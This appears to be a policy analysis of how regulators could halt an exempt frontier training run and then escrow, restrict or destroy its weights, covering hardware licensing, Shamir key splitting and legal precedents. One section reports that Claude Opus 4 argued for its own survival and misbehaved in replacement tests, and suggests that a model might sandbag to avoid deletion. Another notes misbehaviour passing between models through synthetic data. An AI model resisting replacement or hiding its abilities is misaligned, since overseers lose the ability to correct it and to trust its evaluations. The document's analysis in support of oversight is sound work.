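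By hour 6, when a senior official reviews the order, the holder should have listed every copy of the weights. Barnett points out that ordinary training spreads many copies across many chips and saves numerous snapshots. The example model's weights fit in the memory of 50 H100s, so a cluster of 100,000 could hold hundreds of copies at once. Those copies disappear when the chips lose power, but stored copies don't. By day 73 the run has saved about 1,750 hourly snapshots. The list should give each snapshot's location, who has opened it, and its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, which changes if any weight changes. Inspectors can check the list against the training log, which records each save. Every snapshot in the log should appear on the list as kept, copied or deleted.

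The holder and an inspector spend the rest of the day preserving evidence. The holder copies the training code, settings, chip logs, access logs, transcripts and staff messages about the run, and the inspector hashes and seals one set. That set stays on site because the MIRI draft bars inspectors from removing data. The holder keeps a working copy, which it needs for its reply on day 4.

### What a snapshot contains

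A snapshot made for restarting a run contains more than the weights. The optimiser, the part of the training program that decides how far to shift each weight, usually keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent corrections and one of their squared size. Many developers also store a more precise copy of the weights. If both averages and the precise copy use four bytes each, the snapshot takes up 14 bytes per weight, or 28 terabytes for the example model. That is seven times the storage needed just to use the model. The snapshot also records the step number, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generators, so that the resumed run doesn't repeat or skip text.

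With the full snapshot, a stopped run can continue almost where it left off. Meta reported more than 90% effective training time for Llama 3 despite frequent interruptions. After a long halt, engineers also have to replace chips that fail when the power returns. If reloading and checks take six hours, restarting the example run costs $1.2 million, compared with $67 million in rent during a 14-day suspension. Revocation on day 73 would end a run on which the holder had already spent $350 million. Suspension is cheaper than revocation only if the full snapshot survives, so the authority should preserve it even when it expects to revoke, in case the panel disagrees.

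Withholding the optimiser's state would not stop a determined developer, who could restart training from the weights alone, with small updates at first, and rebuild the averages, though this would waste some computation. If the hash still matches when the suspension ends, the holder is resuming with the same model, but someone could have trained a copy in the meantime.

### Checking that the chips are idle or on permitted work

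A power meter is enough to confirm that a cluster is completely idle, because idle chips draw roughly a tenth of the power that working ones do. But the holder will want to use the chips for something else, such as running existing models for customers, to recover some of its $4.8 million a day. Power use then stays high whether the chips are serving customers or secretly training.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware and found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes other work for training. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but that was in cooperative data centres where nobody was disguising it. If such software misjudged 5% of jobs on a cluster running 200 lawful jobs a day, inspectors would have ten false results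 to investigate daily.

Researchers are working on finer measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current of an NVIDIA H200 to check what its owner says it is doing. A related problem is that if a holder can make its declared work appear to need more power than it does, it can hide extra computation within the same electricity use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines this by measuring how the energy per operation changes on an A100, an older chip, when one factor varies at a time. Both papers report measurements of single chips, not of anything near the scale of a 100,000-chip cluster.

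Cruder methods are more useful now. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors rerun declared jobs to see whether they get the same results. Operators can also connect the chips with slow cables, which hinder training because it requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. This barrier is weakening, since start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari. The example model is 200 times larger, so slow cables would probably still work during a two-week suspension. If no method gives enough assurance, the MIRI draft requires operators to turn the chips off, with inspectors or other approved checks confirming that they stay off.

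Inspectors also have to be close by. The draft suggests teams should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. In that time the example run would do 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the draft's threshold for banning a run. An exempt run should therefore have resident inspectors, as American nuclear plants do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two at each plant, but a training run needs at least one on every shift. Cameras and seals can reduce the inspectors' work. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

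### Chips that stop when their licence runs out

Chips could also enforce an exemption's limit themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists three parts that such a system needs: a digital licence, a meter, and a way to stop or slow the chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that manufacturers might add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls them:

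1. The regulator writes a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature, its own name and the number, which must be higher than that of any licence it has used before.
3. The chip records the number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
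4. The allowance falls as the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. Without one, it refuses to compute.

The regulator can end an exemption by issuing no more licences, which is why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes such a system as a pause button. But the run stops only when its current licence runs out. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about six days at 1.8 billion cycles a second. The example run would do 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Shorter licences would stop a run sooner, but they would also stop every lawful run if the regulator's computers failed for a day. In a later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that owners have time to restore a broken connection. Resident inspectors would still have to handle emergencies.

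The later design is harder to defeat. It builds thousands of small circuits into each chip, and each circuit controls something the chip needs, such as the routing of data. Each circuit generates a random number that the regulator must sign, so an old licence is useless. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without breaking the chip. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Petrie's working assumption is 1,000 circuits per chip and two licences a day for each circuit. The example run would then need 200 million signatures a day, so the regulator would have to automate the signing. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so inspectors could cancel what remains by switching the cluster off and on.

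Clock cycles are a poor measure of training, though, because a holder that switches to 8-bit arithmetic gets about twice as many operations from the same licence. The licence is also tied to a chip rather than to the run, so the holder can move the run to other licensed chips. And a chip without a licence can't do lawful work either.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective system. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything entering or leaving the chip. These processors could add up the FLOP used on one model across many chips, and require a current licence only for computation above a threshold. They could also encrypt snapshots so that only approved devices can open them, which would make a missing copy much less worrying. *Technical Options for Flexible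 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that each processor would need a reliable clock to enforce a date. Otherwise an owner could turn the clock back.

In April 2026 Ansari classed on-chip metering and off-switches as plausible ideas without working prototypes, and cited an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to reach enough chips. A pause that began in 2027 would therefore have to operate without them until at least 2032. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about retrofitting, which they think could take one or two years once the technology exists, if governments already know where the chips are. H100s contain counters for operations, but owners can access them through the firmware, so the counters are useful mainly when the exemption holder is honest.

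Congress is considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Nvidia's trade association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster the company could do this. A defence by the bill's supporters, also titled *The Chip Security Act*, stresses that the text doesn't require a kill switch. The law could help show that chips had left an approved site, but not that they had stopped training.

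Security would remain a problem even with better chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that when the same chip runs the AI and checks it, strengthening security may delay or change the whole product, which manufacturers resist. It proposes separate monitoring equipment outside the chip instead. Signing keys are another weak point, because anyone who steals one can license any chip. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, which would give each of them a veto if all had to sign.

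### Ordinary failures

A stop order can also fail because someone didn't receive it or left something off a list.

| Failure | How it shows in records | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| The run continues at another site or in another country | Heavy traffic between sites before the order; later snapshots with higher step numbers | Name every site in the exemption and appoint a contact at each |
| Nobody told the cloud provider | Chip-hours on the bill after the order | Make the provider a party to the exemption |
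| A contractor holds a snapshot | A transfer or outside login that matches nothing on the list of copies | Require a sworn reply from each contractor within 24 hours |
| The holder moves the chips to another project | A new job that reads an old snapshot, or serial numbers missing from the racks | Approve each new job during the suspension |

If half the chips are abroad and keep training, the run still does 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day. An order from one government may have no force in the other country, so before the run starts, both should agree to enforce stop orders. The MIRI draft's register of chip clusters would be too slow to reveal an extra site, because governments need to update it only every 90 days, and the example run would complete 62% of its training in that time.

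Cloud providers already record chip-hours and suspend accounts routinely, but as Ansari points out, each provider's records cover only its own machines. Closing an account may delete its files, so the order should require the provider to stop the computing but keep the stored files.

A contractor with a snapshot doesn't need a large cluster to run the model. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few. The contractor should therefore report every copy. This includes compressed and fine-tuned versions, because their hashes won't match the original's.

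Moving chips to another building is fairly easy to detect. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer, and inspectors can check serial numbers, which they should do without warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises that bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand.

Reassigning chips within the same building takes minutes and leaves only software records, but the training loss can reveal that a stopped run is continuing under the guise of a new one. A new model's first predictions are almost random, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens its loss begins near 11.5. If a supposedly new run begins far below that, it started from already trained weights. Lawful fine-tuning of an older model also starts low, so the inspector should ask for the starting weights and compare them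 with the sealed snapshots. Comparing hashes isn't enough, because changing a single weight produces a different hash.

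## Keeping, escrowing, restricting or destroying the weights

If the authority revokes the example run's exemption on day 73, the developer loses the second half of its training but still has the model that the first half produced. It can run that model on about 50 H100s, which together rent for $2,400 a day. The authority therefore has to decide what may happen to the weights.

### Four outcomes

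| Outcome | Who can use the weights | What they may do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps them | The developer | Run the model for any lawful purpose, but not train it further | Secret fine-tuning needs few chips |
| Restricted use | The developer, on approved machines | Run the model for named purposes | Inspectors can't always tell one purpose from another |
| Escrow | Nobody alone | Nothing, unless enough keyholders agree | Someone may have hidden a copy beforehand |
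| Destruction | Nobody | Nothing | A mistake is permanent, and hidden copies survive |

The mildest outcome resembles the MIRI draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models, because a ban couldn't be enforced when many of the weights are already public. The weights from an exempt run normally aren't public, so the authority has more freedom. It should also be stricter about training, and require a developer that keeps its weights to get approval for any further training, including repairs. The example cluster does 10^23 FLOP in 42 minutes, and a little fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, thought this could almost certainly be done for under 1% of the training cost. In the same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith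 and Ladish did it to the largest Llama 2 model for less than $200.

Restricted use suits a model that is dangerous only in some hands or for some tasks. The order might let hospitals ask the example run's model about drug interactions but forbid its use in AI research. The model would have to run on machines that log every question and are cut off from the developer's other work. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives a single-purpose, isolated network as an example of a stopgap for a model that needs better security than the company can yet provide. Inspectors can sample the logs, but they may not be able to tell whether a request for statistical code is for medicine or AI research.

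Under escrow, the weights still exist but the developer has no usable copy. The authority can later return them, allow supervised research on them or destroy them. Escrow is therefore the natural first step when the facts are in dispute, provided that no single keyholder can unlock the weights.

### Divided keys

Suppose the authority wants five parties to hold the key to the weights, and any three of them to be able to open the store. The developer's engineers, watched by inspectors, encrypt the full snapshot with a random key and wipe every unencrypted copy. They then divide the key by a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It treats the key as a number s and hides it in a curve,

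f(x) = s + ax + bx²,

where a and b are random. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. The five holders receive f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5). Three points determine such a curve, so any three holders can work out f(0), which is s. Two points fit one curve for every possible value of s, so two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key.

A toy version uses the prime 17, with s = 11, a = 3 and b = 5. The shares are 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15. The first three holders recover the key by calculating

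3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 14 = 11.

A real key is a number of about 77 digits, but the procedure is the same. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, protects backups of that system's master key in a similar way. Seven people around the world hold shares, and any five of them can rebuild the key that unlocks the backups.

Under an agreement like the MIRI draft, the five shares could go to the United States, China, the Technical Body, a neutral country such as Switzerland, and a court-appointed trustee representing the developer. The developer shouldn't hold a share because it has the most to gain from an early opening. The American government and the trustee would together hold only two of the three shares needed to decrypt the file. China, the Technical Body and Switzerland would hold three, so the encrypted file should stay in the United States under joint guard, where they can't simply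 collect it. In a purely national pause, a regulator, a court, a national laboratory, an outside auditor and the trustee could hold the shares.

Dividing the key also protects against accidents. If each share has an independent 5% chance of being lost over a decade, the chance of losing three or more is about 0.1%. A thief with an independent 5% chance of stealing each share has the same chance of getting three or more, and would also need the encrypted file. Opening the file is more dangerous, because the whole key is then in one place. The holders should combine their shares inside a sealed machine, and encrypt the weights under a new key when the researchers have finished.

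If China withdrew from the agreement, the other four could still open the store. They could also draw a new curve through the same s, issue themselves new shares and destroy their old ones. China's share would then be worthless by itself.

An American withdrawal would be harder to handle, because the United States would have the file and probably two of the three shares needed to rebuild the key. The remaining holders could respond by destroying their shares, which would make the weights permanently unrecoverable even if the file survived. Any three holders can therefore destroy the weights as well as open them, and the agreement should require them to destroy their shares if the host country expels the guards, without waiting for a notice period to end. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but in January 2003 North Korea announced that it would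 leave the next day, claiming that it had already used up 89 days of notice in 1993.

These measures don't help if someone copied the weights before encryption, or if the departing country trains a new model. With the original code and chips, the United States could repeat 73 days of training in the same time.

### The case for destruction

Theft is the main reason to destroy a dangerous model. In 2023 Anthropic separated the risks of using a model from "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing one. Risks of the second kind add up over time. If a stored copy has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, the chance over 20 years is

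1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%,

and the MIRI draft envisages a halt that could last for decades. The 2% is a guess, but no storage site can promise zero.

Stored weights also make the pause less stable. If the pause collapsed, a country with a stored, half-trained model could resume training that day, while a rival without one would have to start again. Each side would then have a reason to leave first. This advantage shrinks if training methods keep improving. If efficiency tripled each year, then after five years a developer could reproduce the whole example run in 14 hours on the same cluster for about $2.9 million, and an old snapshot would be of little use. If the pause also slowed research on training methods, as the MIRI draft intends, the snapshot would stay useful for longer.

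Destruction also prevents a developer from profiting from a breach. If a holder is caught training for two weeks beyond its budget but keeps the resulting weights, it loses only the right to continue, which it didn't have anyway. A fine could remove the profit in principle, but the authority would have to estimate what the extra training was worth, and a developer racing its rivals might value it far above the cost of renting the compute.

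### The case for keeping a copy

A court reviewing a revocation may need the model, because the authority's evidence consists largely of test results. Once the weights are destroyed, nobody can repeat the tests or show that the evaluators made a mistake. An early destruction order would therefore shield a careless authority from scrutiny as much as a dishonest developer.

On the assumptions used for suspensions, a model that fails two independent tests has a 93% chance of being dangerous, so about one revocation in fourteen would involve a harmless model. If the developer spent $420 million renting compute to train the model, destroying the weights immediately carries an expected loss of about $29 million. This counts as a loss because someone would have to spend the money again to get the model back. The earlier spending is not in itself a reason to keep the weights.

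Dangerous models are also useful to safety researchers, who can look for the first snapshot in which a bad tendency appears and test whether a new monitor would have caught it. Harmless models can't fully replace them because they don't show the behaviour the researchers want to understand. After the July 2026 breach, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and did not announce their destruction.

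These benefits must be weighed against the risk of theft. Suppose a theft would cause a billion dollars of damage if the model is dangerous. At a 2% yearly chance of theft, the expected loss from storage is about 19 million dollars a year. The chance to correct a mistake would justify that loss for about 19 months. If dividing the keys cut the chance of theft to 0.2% a year, it would justify storage for more than 15 years. Both periods would be shorter if the damage were far greater than a billion dollars, which it could be, and longer if the weights were valuable for research. How securely the weights are stored matters more than the general case for keeping them, and a badly guarded copy should be destroyed as soon as the appeal is over.

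### Possible interests of the model

A more speculative reason for keeping weights is that the model may have interests of its own. In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and every future model it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, but doesn't promise to act on them. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the first model to go through the full process retired on 5 January 2026.

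Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping weights: safety, users' attachment to particular models, research on past models, and the welfare of models, which it lists as the most speculative. The safety reason bears directly on revocation. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means but misbehaved when the test left it none. A model that had learned that failing a test leads to deletion might likewise have a reason to hide its abilities, which would undermine the tests that every exemption depends on. An authority could reduce that motive by storing weights by default and destroying them only for stated reasons. How much difference this would make in a real training run is unknown.

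Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* reports that Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights but thought more was needed. A reader commenting on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* proposed restarting old models from time to time, which would better satisfy any wish they have to continue. On that view, keeping an encrypted file that nobody ever opens may do little for the model, but it at least leaves the question open. One copy is enough for that, so concern for the model does not require keeping 1,750 hourly snapshots.

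Anthropic has promised to keep, for as long as the company exists, the weights of models it has released or put to significant internal use. This would rarely protect a model that lost its exemption partway through training, because the company would usually not have done either with it. A public escrow could also keep the weights after their developer had closed.

### What Anthropic's safety policy requires

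Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks once provided for deletion too. Under the first version, if a model passed the next danger level during training before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights. Senior staff would then decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

The October 2024 version turned that decision into a commitment. If the company couldn't give a model the required security, and no temporary measure would do, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights". It expected this to happen rarely, because temporary protections such as the isolated network would usually be available. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the clause unchanged.

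A complete rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has the chapter on restricting deployment and training, which had contained the deletion clause. Version 3.4, the July revision and the latest Anthropic lists, contains no commitment to delete weights.

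In version 3.4, Anthropic explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer stops to meet a strict standard while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company now commits to delays mainly where it has a clear lead or where its competitors also have strong safeguards. That reasoning applies to some extent to deletion, since a company that destroys its best model alone loses an asset while its rivals keep theirs. It is much weaker under a binding pause, where the same order could apply to every developer. For now, Anthropic has publicly promised to preserve certain weights but has made no public promise to delete any, so an authority can't rely on company policy to settle what happens after a revocation.

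### Dangerous pathogens and nuclear material

American law on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could do the most harm, separates securing the material from deciding what happens to it. Under the rule reproduced on FindLaw, a laboratory whose registration the government suspends or revokes must immediately stop all use of the agent, secure it against theft, loss or release, and then follow the health secretary's instructions for disposal. eCFR has almost the same rule for organisms that threaten plants. The text doesn't require destruction, so officials can order a transfer to another registered laboratory.

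This works because the registration covers possession as well as use. The select-agent rules in the eCFR forbid anyone to hold an agent without a registration or an exemption. Each registration names the agents, the activities and the location, and lasts at most three years. A diagnostic laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample normally has seven days to transfer or destroy it, or 30 days for a few toxins.

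A training exemption, by contrast, permits computation. If it doesn't mention the weights, the developer can argue that it still has the right to own the files after its right to train ends. The exemption should therefore make possession of every snapshot conditional from the start, and it could copy the seven-day limit for moving weights into escrow after a lapse.

Nuclear law goes further and lets the government collect the material. Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act allows the regulator to retake all "special nuclear material", meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, as soon as it revokes a licence. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public safety, it may retake the material, or enter the plant and run it, before any of the usual procedures. The word is "retake" because the federal government owned all such material when Congress passed the Act in 1954. Private ownership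 became legal only in 1964. No government has owned the weights of a commercial model, so taking them would raise harder questions about property.

GovInfo's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* separately lets the regulator recapture nuclear material from a licensee that has done nothing wrong, if Congress has declared a war or national emergency and the regulator finds recapture necessary for defence. The government must pay for any damage this causes.

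Both regimes deal with physical objects, which are gone from a site once someone removes them. Weights can be copied, so an official who collects a disk of them can't know that it was the only one. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have a new agency supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, and the agency would have the same difficulty proving that no copy remains.

### Models built on wrongly obtained data

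The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has already ordered companies to destroy models. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement because the company gives up what it gained from breaking the law.

The FTC first ordered the destruction of algorithms in 2019, in a case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The order covered any algorithm that originated "in whole or in part" from that data. Everalbum, a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC required it to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay 1.5 million dollars and destroy algorithms built on data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents'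 consent.

In 2023 Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, had to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed in December 2023 to delete its images and the algorithms built on them, and to tell third parties to do the same. More recent orders have not been limited to AI. In 2024 Avast, a security software company that had sold its users' browsing histories, had to delete the products and algorithms derived from them. Gravy Analytics, a location-data broker, received a similar order in January 2025.

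These orders show that an agency can make a company give up a model as well as its data. They are weaker evidence about a contested case, because nearly all were settlements and the models were small compared with a frontier system. None of the models had cost anything close to the 350 million dollars that the developer in the example run has spent by day 73.

The reasoning behind the remedy fits some breaches better than others. If a developer obtained its exemption by lying, all of the training depends on the lie, much as Everalbum's models depended on the photos. But if it followed the rules until it exceeded its budget, only the training after that point was unlawful. Everalbum couldn't easily have removed the photos' influence from a finished model, but a developer with regular snapshots can go back to the last lawful one. The authority should then take only the weights produced after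 that snapshot.

### Smallpox and a date that kept moving

After the world eradicated smallpox, two laboratories kept the remaining official stocks of the virus, one in Atlanta and one that is now in Koltsovo, in Siberia. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, recommended destroying the stocks on 30 June 1999. In 1999 it postponed the deadline to 2002, and in 2002 it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for further research and set no new date. It discussed the matter again in 2011 and 2014 but set no date, and both laboratories still have the virus.

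Supporters of retention can point out that scientists used live virus in developing treatments, and that the FDA approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in 2018. But the promise of further research can justify another delay at any time. When the Assembly failed to agree, the countries holding the stocks kept them, just as the acceptable purposes under the Stockholm Convention continued in the absence of a decision.

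An authority that wants to store dangerous weights only temporarily should reverse that default. The keyholders could review each stored model after two years, when most appeals should be over, and destroy it unless three of them vote to keep it for a stated research purpose. They could also vote to keep a model for another two years if it is still unclear whether it is dangerous, or if its possible interests concern them.

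The history of smallpox also shows the limits of destruction. In 2014 a government scientist found forgotten smallpox vials from the 1950s in a storeroom near Washington, and two contained live virus. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The smallpox genome is public, so a skilled group might do the same with smallpox. Similarly, someone with the training recipe for a model might be able to recreate it after its weights are destroyed.

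### How far the order reaches

An order that covers only the final weights would be easy to get around, because the developer could resume training from an earlier snapshot. Suppose the example run's model scores 101 after 3 × 10^26 FLOP, on the scale where the authority refuses an exemption at 100. The tests have a two-point error, so a snapshot is safely under the limit only if it scores below 98. If the score rises six points with each doubling of compute, the model passes 98 at about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, on day 62. The order should therefore cover every snapshot from day 62 onward. A developer that kept a snapshot from the day before the order could rebuild the dangerous model for 4.8 million dollars. Starting from day 62 would take 26 days and about 124 million dollars, on a cluster that inspectors would notice.

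Fine-tuned versions should fall under the same decision as the model they came from, because they keep most of its abilities and the fine-tuning may have removed its safeguards. A developer that claims a version is harmless can ask for a separate test.

A smaller model trained on the outputs of the original, a technique called distillation, is harder to classify. Distillation can take little data. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, the model from the example run could write that many in 37 days on 50 H100s at 10% utilisation, for about 90,000 dollars in rent. A rule that ignored distilled models would let the dangerous ability survive in a new model, but one that covered every model trained on any of the original's outputs would include harmless products, and perhaps other companies' models,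 since AI-written text is all over the internet.

The select-agent rules in eCFR suggest an option between the two. The health secretary may exclude a weakened strain that poses no severe threat, but the rules apply again if anyone restores or enhances its virulence. An authority could likewise exclude a distilled model that scores well below the limit, and cover it again after any further training that raises the score. Evaluators could judge how close a model is to being dangerous with a test from Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted an ability as present if a developer could elicit it for less than 1% of the original training cost. For the model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 1% is 21 hours on the full cluster.

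The authority should treat synthetic data with more suspicion than ordinary text. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preferences and misbehaviour from data that seems unrelated, such as lists of numbers. The effect appeared when both models started from the same or closely matched weights, which is common within one company. If the authority revoked the exemption because the model was deceptive, it should seal any training data the model wrote, even if a filter finds nothing wrong with that data. The authority cannot recall answers the model has already given to customers, and most of them do no harm.

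The recipe consists of the code, the settings, the mixture of data and the staff's knowledge of what failed. The authority can seal the files, but engineers will remember much of the recipe and may change employers. Destroying the files would also remove the best evidence of how the danger arose. Limiting the recipe's use is more realistic. The training pause supports this limit, because a developer with only the recipe still has to pay for the whole training run again. That protection weakens as methods improve, which is a reason to guard the recipe even after the weights are gone.

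### Choosing an outcome for each ground

The table applies these rules to versions of the example run.

| Why the exemption ended | State of the run | The latest weights | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Half the chips arrived; the term ends on day 170 at 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, after five tests that each idled the chips for two days, all passed | The developer keeps them for the exemption's purpose, without further training | The full snapshot needed to resume goes into escrow within seven days |
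| Fault: overspent budget | The holder reaches 6 × 10^26 FLOP on a budget of 5.5 × 10^26 | Escrow during the appeal, then destruction | The developer keeps the last snapshot within budget; versions derived from later ones share their fate |
| Fault: a lie in the application | Inspectors discover it on day 73, after 350 million dollars of rent | Escrow during the appeal, then destruction unless a truthful application would have succeeded | The same for all snapshots and derived models |
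| Danger | The model scores 101 at 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Immediate escrow, supervised research, and destruction after two years unless three keyholders vote to keep them | The same for snapshots from day 62 on and derived models that test close to the limit; synthetic data and the recipe under seal |
| Change of policy | A new law lowers the permitted compute on day 73, with every test passed | The developer keeps them for named purposes | The full snapshot goes into escrow in case the law changes back |

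In the overspending case, the developer loses about 15 days of training, worth 70 million dollars in rent, but keeps a model it was entitled to build. That loss and a fine from the authority should together deter a deliberate breach. If the developer lied, the standard comes from the nuclear regulator's power to revoke a licence on facts that would have justified refusing it. This standard does not apply to a developer whose false statement made no difference to the risk.

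A run may fall under two rows. If a developer lied about a dangerous model, the terms for dangerous models should apply first, because researchers and the court may both need the weights, and the penalty for lying can come later. If the developer's security is too poor to protect even a harmless model, the authority should also escrow the weights after a lapse and return them once the defences pass a test.

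## Destroying weights and checking that it was done

The example run's model takes up four terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Someone can copy that drive overnight without altering the file, so inspectors who later examine the original will find no sign of the copy. Inspectors can watch a furnace melt a known copy, but they can only estimate how likely it is that another exists.

A hidden copy can also be smaller than the original. Developers often compress finished models to four bits per weight, with some loss of quality. The example model would then take up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. It would also fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of combined memory on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility.

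### From the list of copies to a certificate

The work starts from the list of copies that the holder made on the day of the stop order. Inspectors have to update it, because escrow, appeals and supervised research all create new copies. Small gaps in the records matter a great deal. If each of the 1,750 snapshots saved by day 73 had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving a copy that nobody recorded, the chance of at least one such copy would be

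1 − 0.999^1750 ≈ 83%.

At one in ten thousand, it would still be 16%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, since one badly configured backup can copy hundreds of snapshots. Clustering lowers the chance that any stray copy remains, but a single mistake can leave many.

Every drive needs a chain of custody, a record of where it has been and who has held it since it entered the data centre. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that if this tracking breaks down, an organisation can show that it erased particular drives but not that it erased them all. Broken drives are easy to lose track of. If the holder kept every full snapshot, it would need about 1,600 drives of 30 terabytes each. At a failure rate of 1.5% a year, about five would fail in 73 days, and manufacturers often want failed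 drives back under warranty. Large storage systems usually spread a file over many drives, so one lost drive would rarely contain a usable model, but it could contain a key.

Under Article V(7) of the MIRI draft, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the Technical Body has certified their destruction. An authority could similarly treat any drive that has ever held a snapshot as still holding it until the drive's destruction is certified.

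Before destroying a file, inspectors should check that it is the right one. Encrypted weights look like random numbers, so a holder could hand over a drive of random data and keep the model. Inspectors can decrypt the file inside a sealed machine, compare its hash with the one on the list, and check that the model's loss on a known text matches the training log.

They can then delete the keys, erase the drives and melt them, in that order, so that a drive lost on the way to the furnace holds nothing readable. Two witnesses who don't work for the holder should check serial numbers at each step. NIST's sample certificate records the drive's make and serial number, the method and tools, how the result was checked, and who did the work, when and where. A certificate for weights should also record the hashes, what happened to the keys, and every copy on the list that nobody could account for.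 Without that last entry, a reader could take the certificate as proof that every copy was destroyed.

### What each method leaves behind

The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, by Chandramouli and Hibbard, describes the main methods and their limits. The final version, published that September, refers readers to an engineering standard, IEEE 2883, or to National Security Agency specifications for most techniques, but keeps its own guidance on deleting encryption keys.

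| Method | What it does | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the key | Makes encrypted weights unreadable in under a second | The encrypted file, other copies of the key, anything saved before encryption |
| Overwriting | Replaces the data in every location that users can reach | Data in a drive's spare areas |
| The drive's own erase command | Clears the spare areas too | Whatever the manufacturer's software misses |
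| Degaussing | Wipes magnetic disks with a strong field | Everything in flash memory, and perhaps data on newer disks |
| Shredding | Cuts the drive into small pieces | Fragments that a laboratory may be able to read |
| Melting or burning | Destroys the material that held the data | Nothing on that drive |

NIST wrote its guidance for owners who want their data gone, but a developer that has lost its exemption may want to keep the data. Deleting the encryption key is fast and works well if the developer is honest. But a typical key is only 32 bytes long, so a dishonest developer could write it on a slip of paper, which is much easier to hide than four terabytes of data, and later use it to recover the model from the encrypted file. The authority should therefore destroy the encrypted file as well.

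Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against relying on key deletion if a drive may have held unencrypted data. An exemption should therefore require the holder to encrypt every snapshot from the first day, with keys generated inside a device that never reveals them. Dividing the key among several parties doesn't prevent copying, because each party can copy its share as easily as a developer can copy a whole key.

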